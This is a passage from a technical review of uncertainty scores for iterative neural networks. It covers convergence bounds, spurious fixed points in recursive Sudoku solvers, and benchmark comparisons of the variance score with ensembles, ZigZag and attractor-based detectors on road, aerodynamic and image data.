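The changes do bound one part of the error, whether or not the comparison with denoising holds. Suppose that each pass leaves at most a fraction $r$ of the distance to a fixed point $y^*$, where $r$ is below 1. This fraction is the contraction factor. The last pass then satisfies

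$$\|y_N - y^*\| \le r\,\|y_{N-1} - y^*\|$$

The previous output can't be further from $y^*$ than the length of the last change plus the distance that remains after it:

$$\|y_{N-1} - y^*\| \le \|y_N - y_{N-1}\| + \|y_N - y^*\|$$

Substituting the second inequality into the first and collecting terms gives

$$\|y_N - y^*\| \le \frac{r}{1-r}\,\|y_N - y_{N-1}\|$$

With $r = 0.5$, the output's distance from the fixed point is at most the size of its last change. With $r = 0.9$, the distance may be up to nine times that size, and with $r = 0.99$, up to 99 times. A small last change is therefore good evidence that the output is near the fixed point only if the network contracts quickly.

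A user can estimate $r$ by dividing the last change by the one before it, but this estimate can be too low when parts of the output converge at different speeds. For example, an output might have two components, one starting 100 units from its fixed value with $r=0.1$ and the other 1 unit away with $r=0.99$. After three passes, the fast component accounts for nearly all of the last two changes, so the estimated $r$ is about 0.1 and the estimated remaining distance is also 0.1. The true distance is 0.98, nearly all of it in the slow component.

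The fixed point may also be wrong. If $y^{\text{gt}}$ is the correct answer, then

$$\|y_N - y^{\text{gt}}\| \le \|y_N - y^*\| + \|y^* - y^{\text{gt}}\|$$

A convergence score can estimate how far the current output is from the fixed point, but not how far the fixed point is from the correct answer. If the outputs settle at 10 and the correct answer is 14, more passes will bring the score to zero but leave an error of 4. The score predicts errors only to the extent that inputs that converge slowly also tend to have wrong fixed points, which has to be established by experiment.

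Designing a network to converge removes the first term but leaves the second. Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor (2026), in *Fixed Points Without Fixed Diffusion*, prove that under mild conditions their network for graph data has exactly one fixed point and reaches it from any positive starting state. That fixed point may still be the wrong answer. Because the proof also covers unfamiliar inputs, a failure to converge can no longer identify them, although the network may still converge more slowly on them.

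Results on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudokus, are consistent with this. Es'kin and Smorkalov (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, add terms to the training loss that push the hidden state towards a stable equilibrium. Their network with 5 million parameters solved 93.7% of the puzzles, and a version with 0.26 million solved 85.4%. The networks in *Solve the Loop* (2026), which also converge rapidly to a fixed point, solved 91.4%. All three were designed to be stable, so they probably converged to a wrong answer on many of the puzzles they failed.

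### Why a slow network can have a low variance

Variance is a poor measure of slowness even when the fixed point is correct. Suppose the outputs start from a blank of 0, the fixed point and the truth are both 10, and the network makes three passes:

| Contraction factor | Outputs | Variance | Last change | Last change × r/(1−r) | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9, 9.9, 9.99 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
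| 0.5 | 5, 7.5, 8.75 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 1, 1.9, 2.71 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 7.29 | 7.29 |

The slowest network has by far the largest error, but its variance is only a fifth of the middle network's. Its outputs are close together because it has barely moved from its blank starting point. The size of the last change ranks the three networks in the same wrong order. Multiplying the last change by $r/(1-r)$ gives the exact error here, because every pass removes the same fraction of the remaining error.

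For three passes that start at a distance $d$ from the fixed point, the variance works out as

$$\frac{2}{9}\,d^2\,r^2(1-r)(1-r^3)$$

The variance is zero at $r=0$, rises to a maximum near $r=0.57$, and falls back to zero at $r=1$. A low variance can therefore mean either that the first output was already right or that the network is making almost no progress. Including the blank start as a fourth value would not help. The variances in the table would become about 17.5, 11.2 and 1.0, so the most accurate network would have the highest variance and the least accurate the lowest.

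Supervising every output, as Durasov and colleagues do, makes the stuck case less likely because training then heavily penalizes slow early improvement. The slowest network in the table has errors of 9, 8.1 and 7.29, so its summed squared loss is about 200, compared with 33 for the middle network and 1 for the fastest.

This reduces the undetected error, though the ranking by variance can still be wrong. If training brings the first output to within 1 unit of the truth, a contraction factor of 0.9 gives a final error of 0.81 and a variance of 0.006, while a factor of 0.5 gives a smaller error, 0.25, and a larger variance, 0.097. The worst undetected error falls from 7.29 to 0.81, but only on inputs like those in training. An unfamiliar input may still leave the network close to its blank start. Recording the ratio of the last two changes along with the variance is therefore useful, because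 a ratio near 1 is a warning even when the variance is low.

### Stable answers that are wrong

Some networks have several fixed points for the same input, and only some of these give the correct answer. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) calls a stable state that gives a wrong answer a spurious fixed point. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) studies such states in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small recursive network that solves 55.0% of Sudoku-Extreme. The model has spurious fixed points even though training compares its answer with the correct one after every pass, so supervising every output does not prevent them.

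Ren and Liu first measured the error after each pass. Averaged over many puzzles, it falls smoothly. For a single puzzle, it usually drops a little, stays level for many passes and then either falls to zero almost at once or never does. They then projected the paths of the hidden state onto a plane and found four patterns. The last column below gives the variance that each would probably produce:

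| Path of the hidden state | Final answer | Likely variance |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the solution within a few passes | correct | low |
| Lingers near one point, then jumps to the solution | correct | high |
| Wanders or oscillates | wrong | high |
| Settles at a false fixed point | wrong | low |

A convergence score would handle the first and third patterns well, but it would raise a false alarm on the second and miss the error in the fourth. A rule that stops the loop when changes become small could also fail on the second pattern, by stopping at the false point just before the jump.

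In another experiment, Ren and Liu took a puzzle for which the model has two fixed points, one correct and one false, and started the model from many hidden states around them. Each point attracted the states nearest to it, with a clear boundary between the two regions. The model reached the solution in one or two passes if it started on the correct side, but otherwise stayed near the false point for a long and variable number of passes, sometimes forever. Ren and Liu conclude that the model keeps the first fixed point it encounters, usually the one closest to where it starts, and they call this guessing.

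Their test for telling a true fixed point from a false one is to count violations of the rules of Sudoku:

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat{y}) = \sum_{u}\sum_{d=1}^{9}\max\big(0,\ \text{count}(d,u)-1\big)$$

Here $u$ runs over all rows, columns and boxes, and $\text{count}(d,u)$ is the number of times digit $d$ appears in $u$. A correct grid scores 0. Changing one of its cells from 3 to 7 creates a second 7 in that cell's row, column and box, so the score becomes 3. In the experiment with two fixed points, the false one was a shallow local minimum of this score. On the straight path from it to the true one, the score rose slightly and then fell to zero. This may explain why the model gets stuck, although Ren and Liu caution that it is too early to say the model minimizes such a quantity.

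Counting rule violations in a Sudoku grid requires no answer key, but the grid must also be compared with the original clues. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model can overwrite digits that the puzzle supplied, so it could produce a legal grid that solves a different puzzle. *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) reports a few Sudokus that settle to a stable but wrong grid, and it proposes using rule violations to decide when to restart. Tasks such as road mapping have no equivalent test, because a map with a missing street breaks no rule.

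Ren and Liu also found the opposite failure, in which the model reaches a correct answer and then changes it. On puzzles with only one row or one cell missing, it stayed stable about 75% of the time. It sometimes failed on every pass to solve a puzzle with a single empty cell. It had trained only on very hard puzzles, so easy ones were unfamiliar. Adding copies of the training puzzles with some of the hidden digits revealed removed the instability and raised accuracy on the hard puzzles to 59.9%.

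Running the model on equivalent versions of a puzzle helped much more. Swapping two digits throughout a Sudoku, such as 3 and 7, does not change its logic, but the model processes the result as a new input and may reach a different fixed point. A majority vote over relabelled versions raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%, and adding the simplified training puzzles and votes from ten versions of the model saved during training raised it to 96.9%. Disagreement between such runs could reveal a false fixed point that the output of a single run does not, but the extra runs require several times the computation.

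*Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour in the Tiny Recursive Model, a smaller relative of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. In one case where the model's answer was wrong, a further step changed the hidden state by only $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ of its size. No threshold on the size of the change would catch that error. The model also gave correct answers while its hidden state was still changing.

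Running the model for more steps fixes some failures. With the usual number of steps, it solved 86.0% of the Sudokus and 91.6% of a set of hard mazes. Shi and colleagues then ran it for up to 6,400 steps and counted a puzzle as solved if any step gave a correct answer. The share of Sudokus solved rose to 98.2%, so most of those failures had been unfinished rather than permanently stuck. The share of mazes solved stayed at 91.6%.

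Shi and colleagues added random noise to saved hidden states from the remaining failed runs and continued from there, but this recovered none of the puzzles at any noise level they tried. Testing an answer by disturbing the state and checking whether the state returns would therefore make these wrong answers look robust. Adding noise at the start of a run recovered many more puzzles, but the effect dropped sharply after two steps.

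Changing the input worked better. When Shi and colleagues wrote a tentative digit into the puzzle at the false fixed point described above, the relative change per step rose from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to 0.225, and the model then reached the correct solution. They prove that changing the input can make a false fixed point disappear. Their search over tentative entries and equivalent versions of the puzzle solved 99.7% of the Sudokus without using a rule checker to select the answer.

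### Measurements taken after convergence

Once the hidden state has stopped changing, further measurements of it provide no information about how the network got there. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for looped networks. At a fixed point, skipping a pass leaves the output unchanged, successive states are identical, and the network's sensitivity to small changes in its state is the same at each pass. This holds at every fixed point, including those that give a wrong answer. If the state is only nearly fixed but still contracting, the measurements differ by amounts proportional to the remaining changes.

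Zhang and colleagues tested 64 looped transformers on two simple tasks, one of which was to state at each position in a string of bits whether the number of ones so far was odd. All 64 were perfect on strings of the lengths used in training, but their accuracy on longer strings ranged from 0 to 100%. In the 50 networks that solved enough longer strings to test, skipping a pass never changed a correct answer. No measure of similarity between passes had a rank correlation above 0.32 in absolute value with accuracy on longer strings.

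One proposed measure is convergence time, the first pass after which the decoded answer at a given position no longer changes. Because it depends on the early passes, it can distinguish networks that end in equally stable states. In networks trained with as many passes as there are positions, the correct answers advanced by exactly one position per pass, so a string of 32 positions needed about 32 passes.

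Zhang and colleagues tested three further groups of 16 networks, with the networks in each group differing only in their random start. They measured how much of a training-length string each network solved within its allotted passes. This predicted which networks would do well on longer strings, with AUROCs of 0.94, 1.00 and 0.84. The AUROCs for the similarity of successive states were 0.44, 0.03 and 0.37. In the second group, similarity was informative in reverse, because the networks whose states still differed between passes were the ones that did well.

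These experiments compare whole networks rather than individual answers, and the better measure requires known solutions, but they still bear on how to build a convergence score. A score based only on the last change becomes uninformative once every input has settled, so for a network that makes many passes, the score should also use some record of the earlier ones. A longer input can need more passes without its answer being any less reliable, so it is safest to compare pass counts between inputs of similar size.

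### Constant outputs on unfamiliar inputs

Durasov and colleagues expect unfamiliar inputs to make the outputs vary. However, in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that ordinary networks' predictions tended to move towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data, which could make the outputs vary less. This constant was usually close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that is the frequency of each class in the training data, for example 10% each for ten equally common classes. For a network trained with squared error, it is the average target.

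The pattern appeared across eight datasets of images and text, three loss functions and two kinds of architecture. Kang and colleagues measured unfamiliarity by training a simple classifier to tell the new data from the training data. The easier the two sets were to tell apart, the closer the predictions were to the constant.

Kang and colleagues use a network's internal signals to explain why its outputs for unfamiliar inputs tend toward a constant. Training aligns each layer's weights with the signals that familiar inputs produce. Unfamiliar inputs produce signals that match the weights less well, so the signals shrink as they pass through the later layers. The output then depends mostly on the biases, which are fixed numbers that each layer adds regardless of the input. When Kang and colleagues set the signal at a late layer to zero, the output was close to the best constant prediction.

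If an iterative network behaves the same way, every pass over a very unfamiliar input would return nearly the same constant, because the influence of the previous answer would shrink along with that of the image. The variance would then be low. A road mapper might produce the same featureless map three times, and the map would score as reliable. This is an inference, because Kang and colleagues did not test iterative networks.

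Durasov and colleagues saw erratic outputs outside the training range, but their sine-curve network had only two numbers as input. Kang and colleagues limit their finding to inputs with many dimensions, such as images, so the erratic outputs do not rule it out. Both effects could also occur in one network, with the variance rising for slightly unfamiliar images and falling again for extreme ones. An engineer can check for this by adding increasing blur or noise to familiar images and plotting the variance at each level. If the variance eventually falls, a second check for outputs close to the constant would catch cases that the variance misses.

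Such a check would not catch everything either. Kang and colleagues report that handwritten digits altered to fool a classifier produced stronger internal signals than normal digits and predictions further from the constant. When they tested a network that estimates age from faces, its predictions moved towards the constant if they blurred the photographs, but away from it if they added speckled noise. The network predicted higher ages for the speckled faces, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

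## How well the score predicts errors and detects unfamiliar inputs

Theory does not establish how closely slow convergence tracks error, so the evidence for convergence scores comes from experiments. In the main ones, Durasov and colleagues compared the variance of successive outputs with the disagreement of a deep ensemble and with Monte Carlo dropout on road maps, wings, cars and handwritten digits.

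### Errors in road maps

The road experiments use two collections of aerial photographs. RoadTracer covers forty cities in six countries, while Massachusetts covers both towns and countryside, with roads from small paths to highways. Every method starts from the same U-Net design, and the iterative version adds a recurrent unit in the middle of the network. The table gives the correlation between uncertainty and error across crops of the photographs, multiplied by 100, next to a measure of how well the maps preserve path lengths:

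| Method | Path lengths, RoadTracer | Correlation, RoadTracer | Path lengths, Massachusetts | Correlation, Massachusetts | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 58.8 | 59.7 | 59.7 | 32.5 | 5× |
| Ensemble of five U-Nets | 68.8 | 79.4 | 67.5 | 76.4 | 5× |
| Iterative U-Net | 77.2 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 87.5 | 2.7× |
| Ensemble of five iterative U-Nets | 78.4 | 79.2 | 78.8 | 76.5 | 13.5× |

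The variance score tracked errors somewhat less well than the ordinary ensemble on RoadTracer but clearly better on Massachusetts, and it took about half the prediction time. The squared correlation is the share of the variation in error that a straight-line relationship with the score accounts for. It is 56% on RoadTracer and 76% on Massachusetts for the variance score, compared with 63% and 58% for the ensemble.

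The variance score's lead on Massachusetts almost disappears when measured by rAULC, which depends only on the order of the crops. The variance score has an rAULC of 79.3 and the ensemble 78.7. On RoadTracer, the ensemble leads by 72.2 to 69.2. The variance score's main advantage on Massachusetts is therefore that its relationship with error is closer to a straight line. That helps with estimating the size of an error from the score, but makes little difference when choosing the most uncertain crops to send to a human checker.

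These figures describe whole crops. Averaging over 262,144 pixels cancels much of the noise in individual pixels, so a high correlation is weak evidence that the variance map locates the wrongly predicted stretch of road within a crop. Some of the correlation may also come from what the photographs show. A crop full of tangled streets gives the network more chances to make mistakes and to change its prediction than a crop of open fields. Comparing the score with a count of road pixels would show how much of the correlation this explains.

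### Better maps or better uncertainty

The iterative network also made better maps than a single U-Net. On RoadTracer, it found 77.8% of the road pixels, compared with 59.5% for the U-Net, and the share of predicted road pixels that were correct was the same for both networks, at 85.2%. On Massachusetts, the share of predicted road pixels that were correct rose from 81.5% to 92.3%, but the share of road pixels found fell from 91.4% to 86.7%. These gains are a good reason to use an iterative network, but they don't show how well its uncertainty score works.

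The ensemble of iterative networks produces maps about as good as those of a single iterative network, but its uncertainty comes from disagreement between networks instead of changes between passes. With accuracy nearly equal, changes between passes gave the higher correlation on Massachusetts (87.5 against 76.5), while disagreement between networks gave the higher one on RoadTracer (79.2 against 74.7).

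Both ensembles measure uncertainty by disagreement among their members, but the one with iterative members makes much better maps. Replacing ordinary members with iterative ones raised the path-length measure by about 10 points on each dataset. The correlation between uncertainty and error hardly changed, going from 79.4 to 79.2 on RoadTracer and from 76.4 to 76.5 on Massachusetts. The variance score's results therefore seem to depend on the score itself rather than on map quality. Whether it beats an ensemble depends on the photographs, but two datasets are too few to tell which kinds favour it.

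### Unfamiliar places, shapes and digits

Durasov and colleagues also measured how well each method's uncertainty separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. The results, as AUROC, were:

| Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | Dropout | Ensemble | Variance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadTracer photographs | Massachusetts photographs | 0.613 | 0.670 | 0.671 |
| Wings | the 200 best-performing wings | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
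| Cars | the 200 best-performing cars | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional network | pictures of clothing | 0.944 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Handwritten digits, fully connected network | pictures of clothing | 0.615 | 0.895 | 0.896 |

The variance score roughly matches the ensemble everywhere except on cars. Some of the differences are too small to interpret. On wings, for example, the difference between 0.87 and 0.88 is smaller than the standard error, which is almost 0.02 for an AUROC of about 0.87 with 300 familiar and 200 unfamiliar wings. The gap of 0.04 on cars is harder to attribute to chance.

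A score with an AUROC of 0.67 detects unfamiliar crops poorly. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar crops follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the familiar crops would catch only about 15% of the unfamiliar ones. Catching 95% of the unfamiliar crops would mean flagging about 85% of the familiar ones too. Under the same assumption and at the same 5% false alarm rate, an AUROC of 0.87 corresponds to catching 48% of unfamiliar inputs and 0.985 to catching 92%.

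The variance score had a higher PR-AUC than the ensemble on the road photographs, at 72.1 against 67.9. Massachusetts crops probably made up a larger share of its highest-scoring images, which would help a team with time to check only those.

The low AUROC may be due to the test as much as to the score. Durasov and colleagues describe RoadTracer as mainly city centres and, for this test, describe Massachusetts as rural. But Massachusetts also contains urban neighbourhoods, so some of its crops may look much like the training photographs. The test also does not measure how accurate the network's maps of Massachusetts were, so a low uncertainty score there could be a failure to flag a bad map or a correct indication that the map was good.

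For the wings and cars, Durasov and colleagues held out the shapes with the best aerodynamic performance. This suits designers, who want to find shapes better than any in the training data, but it also means that the unfamiliar wings have higher lift-to-drag ratios than the familiar ones, and that ratio is what the network predicts. The network starts from an answer of zero, so if each pass removed the same fraction of the remaining distance, a wing with twice the ratio would get four times the variance even if the network were equally reliable on both. Part of the 0.87 could therefore come from the size of the answer. Ranking the wings by predicted ratio alone would test this. For cars, the effect should make unfamiliar shapes harder to detect, because the best cars have low drag.

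The AUROC may also depend on how many shapes count as unfamiliar. *ZigZag* tested the earlier two-pass method on 2,000 wings and held out only the top 5%, all with ratios above 60. The AUROC was 0.992 for ZigZag and 0.972 for an ensemble. The 2024 experiment held out the top 13% of 1,500 wings, and the ensemble reached only 0.88. A larger group includes more wings just beyond the cut-off, which resemble the training data more closely. The networks also differed, so group size may not explain the whole drop. Still, the size of the ensemble's drop shows that the two papers' AUROCs are not comparable.

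Architecture can affect the score's performance as much as data does. On the same digits and pictures of clothing, changing from a convolutional to a fully connected network lowered the variance score's AUROC from 0.985 to 0.896, although accuracy on the digits fell only from 99.0% to 97.4%.

### Choosing which shapes to simulate

Durasov and colleagues also used the score to search for better wings. Simulating the airflow around a shape is slow, so engineers train a network on a few simulated shapes and use its predictions to choose which to simulate next. Choosing only the shapes with the best predictions can limit the search to designs similar to those already simulated. Bayesian optimisation avoids this by also favouring shapes whose predictions are uncertain.

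The search ran as follows:

1. Train the network on 100 randomly chosen wings with known simulation results.
2. Predict the lift-to-drag ratio of every remaining wing, including the held-out ones.
3. Rank the wings by predicted ratio plus three times the uncertainty.
4. Take the ten highest and adjust each shape in ten small steps that raise its ranking value.
5. Simulate the ten adjusted wings, add them to the training data and repeat.

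For example, a wing with a predicted ratio of 50 and an uncertainty of 4 has a ranking value of 62, so it ranks above a wing with a predicted ratio of 55 and an uncertainty of 1, whose value is 58. The first wing may turn out worse, but the network would learn more from its simulation.

Over three complete runs, the search with the iterative network found wings with higher ratios than searches with an ensemble, dropout, a Gaussian process (a standard statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty) or two methods that don't estimate uncertainty. Durasov and colleagues report that the difference was statistically significant. It remained when they left out the shape adjustments in step 4, which added only a small further gain.

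Much of the iterative network's advantage may come from better predictions, so this result does not establish that its uncertainty was better. It predicted lift-to-drag ratios more accurately than the other methods, especially with few training examples, which matters greatly in a search that begins with 100 simulations. Its uncertainty was about as good as the ensemble's at recognising the held-out wings. Repeating the search with the iterative network's predictions alone, and again with those predictions and an ensemble's uncertainty, would help to separate the causes.

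The scale of the uncertainty also affects the search, but not AUROC. Doubling every uncertainty is equivalent to raising the multiplier in step 3 from three to six, which makes the search more exploratory. The spread of three successive outputs may not be on the same scale as the spread of five networks, so a fair comparison would tune the multiplier separately for each method.

### Calibration errors and a repeated figure

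Durasov and colleagues report lower calibration errors for the variance score than for the ensemble on all four of their main datasets:

| Dataset | Dropout | Ensemble | Variance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadTracer | 0.997 | 1.138 | 0.475 |
| Massachusetts | 0.558 | 0.794 | 0.419 |
| Wings | 1.758 | 1.162 | 1.142 |
| Cars | 0.267 | 0.232 | 0.227 |

Several of these values exceed 1, so they are not on the usual scale. *ZigZag* had already pointed out that expected calibration error requires uncertainties expressed as probabilities. A variance must first be converted to a probability, and the result depends on the conversion. The differences for wings and cars are only about 2%. With the convolutional network, the error for digits is 0.013, against 0.018 for the ensemble. The error for digits is on a plausible scale because a classifier produces probabilities.

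A lower calibration error is also a limited advantage because rescaling can often correct a poor scale. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, reserved 100 car shapes and used them to compute a correction factor for each predicted quantity:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}}$$

Here $e_i$ is the error at point $i$ and $\sigma_i$ is the predicted standard deviation. If errors are typically twice as large as predicted, $s$ is about 2, and multiplying every $\sigma_i$ by $s$ corrects the overall scale. For familiar cars, this rescaling brought the share of true values inside the predicted intervals close to the intended level for all three methods tested. It does not change the order of the points within each quantity, so it cannot fix a score that ranks errors badly.

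Ensembles of iterative networks have an rAULC of exactly 69.03 on both RoadTracer and Massachusetts, although every other measure differs between the two. This value is close to those of the other good methods on RoadTracer (69.23 and 72.19) but about ten points below them on Massachusetts (79.27 and 78.65). A copying error in the Massachusetts column seems more likely than a coincidence, so that figure is not reliable evidence that the single iterative network ranks errors better than the ensemble.

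### Results for ZigZag

*ZigZag* tests its two-pass score on more kinds of data than the 2024 work does, against five-member ensembles and eight other methods. The main results are averages over three training runs:

| Task | Unfamiliar inputs | rAULC, ensemble | rAULC, ZigZag | AUROC, ensemble | AUROC, ZigZag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | clothing | 0.958 | 0.961 | 0.984 | 0.982 |
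| Small photographs (CIFAR) | house numbers | 0.911 | 0.897 | 0.915 | 0.901 |
| ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-O | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Age from faces | cartoon faces | 0.047 | 0.045 | 0.755 | 0.773 |
| Lift-to-drag ratio of wings | best 5% of wings | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.972 | 0.992 |
| Drag of cars | streamlined cars | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.954 | 0.956 |
| Air pressure on cars | streamlined cars | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

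ZigZag comes close to the ensemble on most tasks, using two passes through one network where the ensemble uses five networks. On CIFAR, the ensemble's AUROC is higher by 0.014, which is several times the variation between training runs, so the difference is probably real. When the ensemble was limited to two networks to match ZigZag's prediction time, ZigZag did better on digits and CIFAR, and slightly better on ImageNet.

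Neither method usefully detects images from ImageNet-O, which are designed to be hard to classify correctly. Their AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.56 are barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and none of the other methods did better. How well a method detects images of clothing with a network trained on digits is therefore a poor guide to how well it detects unusual photographs with a network trained on photographs.

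The two car tasks use the same split of familiar and streamlined cars, but ZigZag's AUROC is 0.956 when the network predicts drag and 0.84 when it predicts pressure. The pressure score averages the uncertainty over every point on the surface, which could dilute high uncertainty in the few places where a streamlined car is unusual. The two networks also differ, so averaging may not explain the whole gap.

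The very low rAULC values for age, lift-to-drag ratio and drag come partly from the formula. For numerical predictions, *ZigZag* measures performance as one divided by the average error, which becomes very large when a few errors are close to zero. Suppose four predictions have errors of 0.01, 1, 2 and 3. A perfect ordering has an rAULC of 1 by definition. Swapping only the two best predictions lowers it to about 0.02, even though the worst predictions still come last. These values are therefore suitable for comparing methods on one dataset, but not for comparison with the values for classifiers.

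The entropy of an ordinary classifier's predicted probabilities already provides an uncertainty score. Its rAULC was 0.884 on CIFAR, compared with 0.897 for ZigZag, and 0.80 on ImageNet, compared with 0.82. ZigZag's second pass therefore added little to error ranking on photographs. It helped more with detecting unfamiliar images on CIFAR, where the AUROC rose from 0.825 to 0.901. The ZigZag network was also more accurate on CIFAR, at 92.8% compared with 89.0%, so some of the gain may come from better classification. The 2024 comparison on digits doesn't include the entropy of a single network, which would have required the least computation of the alternatives.

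In *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?*, Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025) later examined what this kind of feedback measures. Two of them had also worked on ZigZag, so their work is not an independent check. They say the earlier method works in practice but has little theoretical justification. Their version trains on two independent measurements for each input, such as two readings from the same wind-tunnel setting. Once the input is known, the first reading provides no further information about the second. So if a well-calibrated network changes its second prediction after receiving the first answer, it must have failed to learn something about the input.

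Most datasets have only one label for each input, and ZigZag uses it both as the extra input and as the target. Foglia and colleagues prove that a calibrated network trained this way can estimate only total uncertainty, which combines noise and ignorance. This held in a small experiment, where they trained a network on points from a curve with noise concentrated near the middle. When each input had two measurements, the score was large only outside the training range, but when one measurement was used twice, it also peaked where the data were noisy.

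Foglia and colleagues then tested the two-measurement version on a real wing in a wind tunnel. They trained the network on airspeeds from 7.3 to 14.1 metres per second and tested it at 4.7. The share of variation that the network explained fell from 99% to 83%, and the average score rose about thirteenfold, though it varied widely between runs. In a test on drone propeller noise, leaving two-bladed propellers out of the training data raised the score by 139%, while leaving out three-bladed ones raised it by 49%. The network was less accurate on the two-bladed propellers, which lay at the edge of the data, so the score rose more where the network was less accurate. They did not compare the score with an ensemble, and they caution that their theorems give no guarantee for unfamiliar inputs.

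### Paths towards the attractors of an autoencoder

In *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025) made repeated passes through autoencoders that were not trained to iterate. An autoencoder's encoder turns an image into a code, and its decoder turns the code back into an image. Decoding a code and encoding the result gives a new code, and repeating this produces a path of codes. The path often ends near an attractor, a fixed point that draws in nearby codes.

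Their detector first computes the attractors that 2,000 training images lead to. For a new image it follows the path of codes $z_1, \ldots, z_N$ and averages the distance from each to the nearest of those attractors:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d(z_i, Z^*_{\text{train}})$$

A path with distances of 6, 3 and 1 scores 3.3, while one with distances of 8, 7 and 7 scores 7.3. An input can therefore score high either because it approaches the training attractors slowly or because it settles somewhere else. A score based only on changes between passes would miss the second case.

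Fumero and colleagues tested this on a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of images, which had learned from ImageNet. They compared it with three other scores on four collections of unfamiliar images. The AUROCs, multiplied by 100, were:

| Score | Scenes (SUN397) | Places (Places365) | Textures | Plants and animals (iNaturalist) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to attractors along the path | 91.2 | 91.0 | 92.6 | 91.3 |
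| Distance from the training average, adjusted for spread | 58.0 | 45.0 | 90.0 | 87.0 |
| Average distance to the 2,000 nearest training images | 42.6 | 32.4 | 89.4 | 68.6 |
| Reconstruction error | 49.5 | 50.9 | 49.1 | 23.6 |

With a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the path score detected between 70% and 74% of the unfamiliar ones. Its results varied much less across the four collections than those of the other scores. However, the comparison overstates its advantage because some of the other scores did worse than guessing. The neighbour-based score averages over 2,000 neighbours, which is a coarse measure of similarity, and it might have done better with fewer. The test did not include a wider set of current detectors.

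Reconstruction error is the distance between an image and the autoencoder's copy of it, which is the change made by a single pass. It was useless or misleading on all four collections. *ZigZag* found similar problems with separate autoencoders, whose reconstruction error had an AUROC of 0.94 for detecting clothing among digits but only 0.38 for detecting house numbers among CIFAR photographs. A value below 0.5 means the autoencoder copied the unfamiliar images more accurately than the familiar ones, probably because the unfamiliar images were simpler. Fumero and colleagues' good results therefore depend on something beyond the size of the first change, such as the later part of the path or the stored attractors. They did not test these two parts of the score separately.

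Another of their experiments suggests that the path contains information that its endpoint doesn't. As they trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits, the attractors reached from random noise became more like those reached from real digits, while the paths from noise and from digits became easier to tell apart. The method applies to fewer networks than the variance score, because it needs a network whose output can be fed back in as input. An ordinary classifier, which turns an image into a label, would need an added decoder.

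### Later comparisons

As of December 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated the road, wing or car experiments, and no published study appears to compare the variance score with current out-of-distribution detectors. The later work that builds on the score comes mostly from the same group. *IT³* (Durasov, Shocher and colleagues, 2024) adapts the network to each new input by reducing the distance between the outputs of successive applications, which improved predictions on unfamiliar images, aerodynamic shapes and aerial photographs. A system that does this should record the distance before adapting, because a small distance afterwards partly reflects the adaptation.

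The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that deep ensembles have a smaller advantage over other methods when the individual networks are well calibrated. A recent comparison by Tangsali and colleagues at NVIDIA covers ensembles, a form of dropout and a method based on Gaussian processes, but not a score computed from successive outputs.

Their car experiment would be a stronger test of the variance score than holding out the best performers. They trained on 3,252 fastbacks, cars with a continuous slope from roof to tail, and tested on 100 new fastbacks, 100 notchbacks and 100 estate cars. The unfamiliar cars differ in body style, so a score can't automatically rely on extreme drag values to detect them. They also measured a single network's relative error in surface pressure, which was 0.231 on fastbacks, 0.235 on notchbacks and 0.304 on estate cars.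 Notchbacks were therefore new to the network but barely harder to predict than fastbacks. A score that ranks errors well should give the two styles nearly the same uncertainty, whereas one that detects unfamiliar shapes well should flag the notchbacks.

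## Networks trained to report uncertainty at each step

A convergence score uses only the answers a network already produces, so it cannot flag a wrong answer that has stopped changing. Another approach adds a second output, or head, and trains it alongside the answer to estimate the network's uncertainty on every pass. This estimate can stay high after the network settles on a wrong answer, if the head learned during training to recognise similar mistakes.

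### Uncertainty in optical flow without labelled motion

Training an uncertainty head usually requires examples with known errors. These are scarce for optical flow, because measuring the true motion of every pixel in real video is expensive. *U2Flow* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to estimate both the flow and its uncertainty without any labelled motion.

The design follows RAFT. The network first compares every location in one frame with every location in the next and stores the similarities. On each of 12 passes, a recurrent unit looks up the similarities around the points where the current flow leads, and updates a hidden state. The rest of the pass has four steps:

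1. One set of layers extracts flow features $f$ from the hidden state. The uncertainty head computes $\alpha = \log \sigma^2$, the logarithm of a variance, for each location.
2. The network converts the variance to a weight, $s = 1/(1+\sigma^2)$. A variance of 1 gives a weight of 0.5, and a variance of 9 gives 0.1.
3. It multiplies the flow features by this weight, which suppresses them where the flow is unreliable.
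4. A last set of layers receives the original features, the weighted features and $\alpha$, and outputs a correction to the flow.

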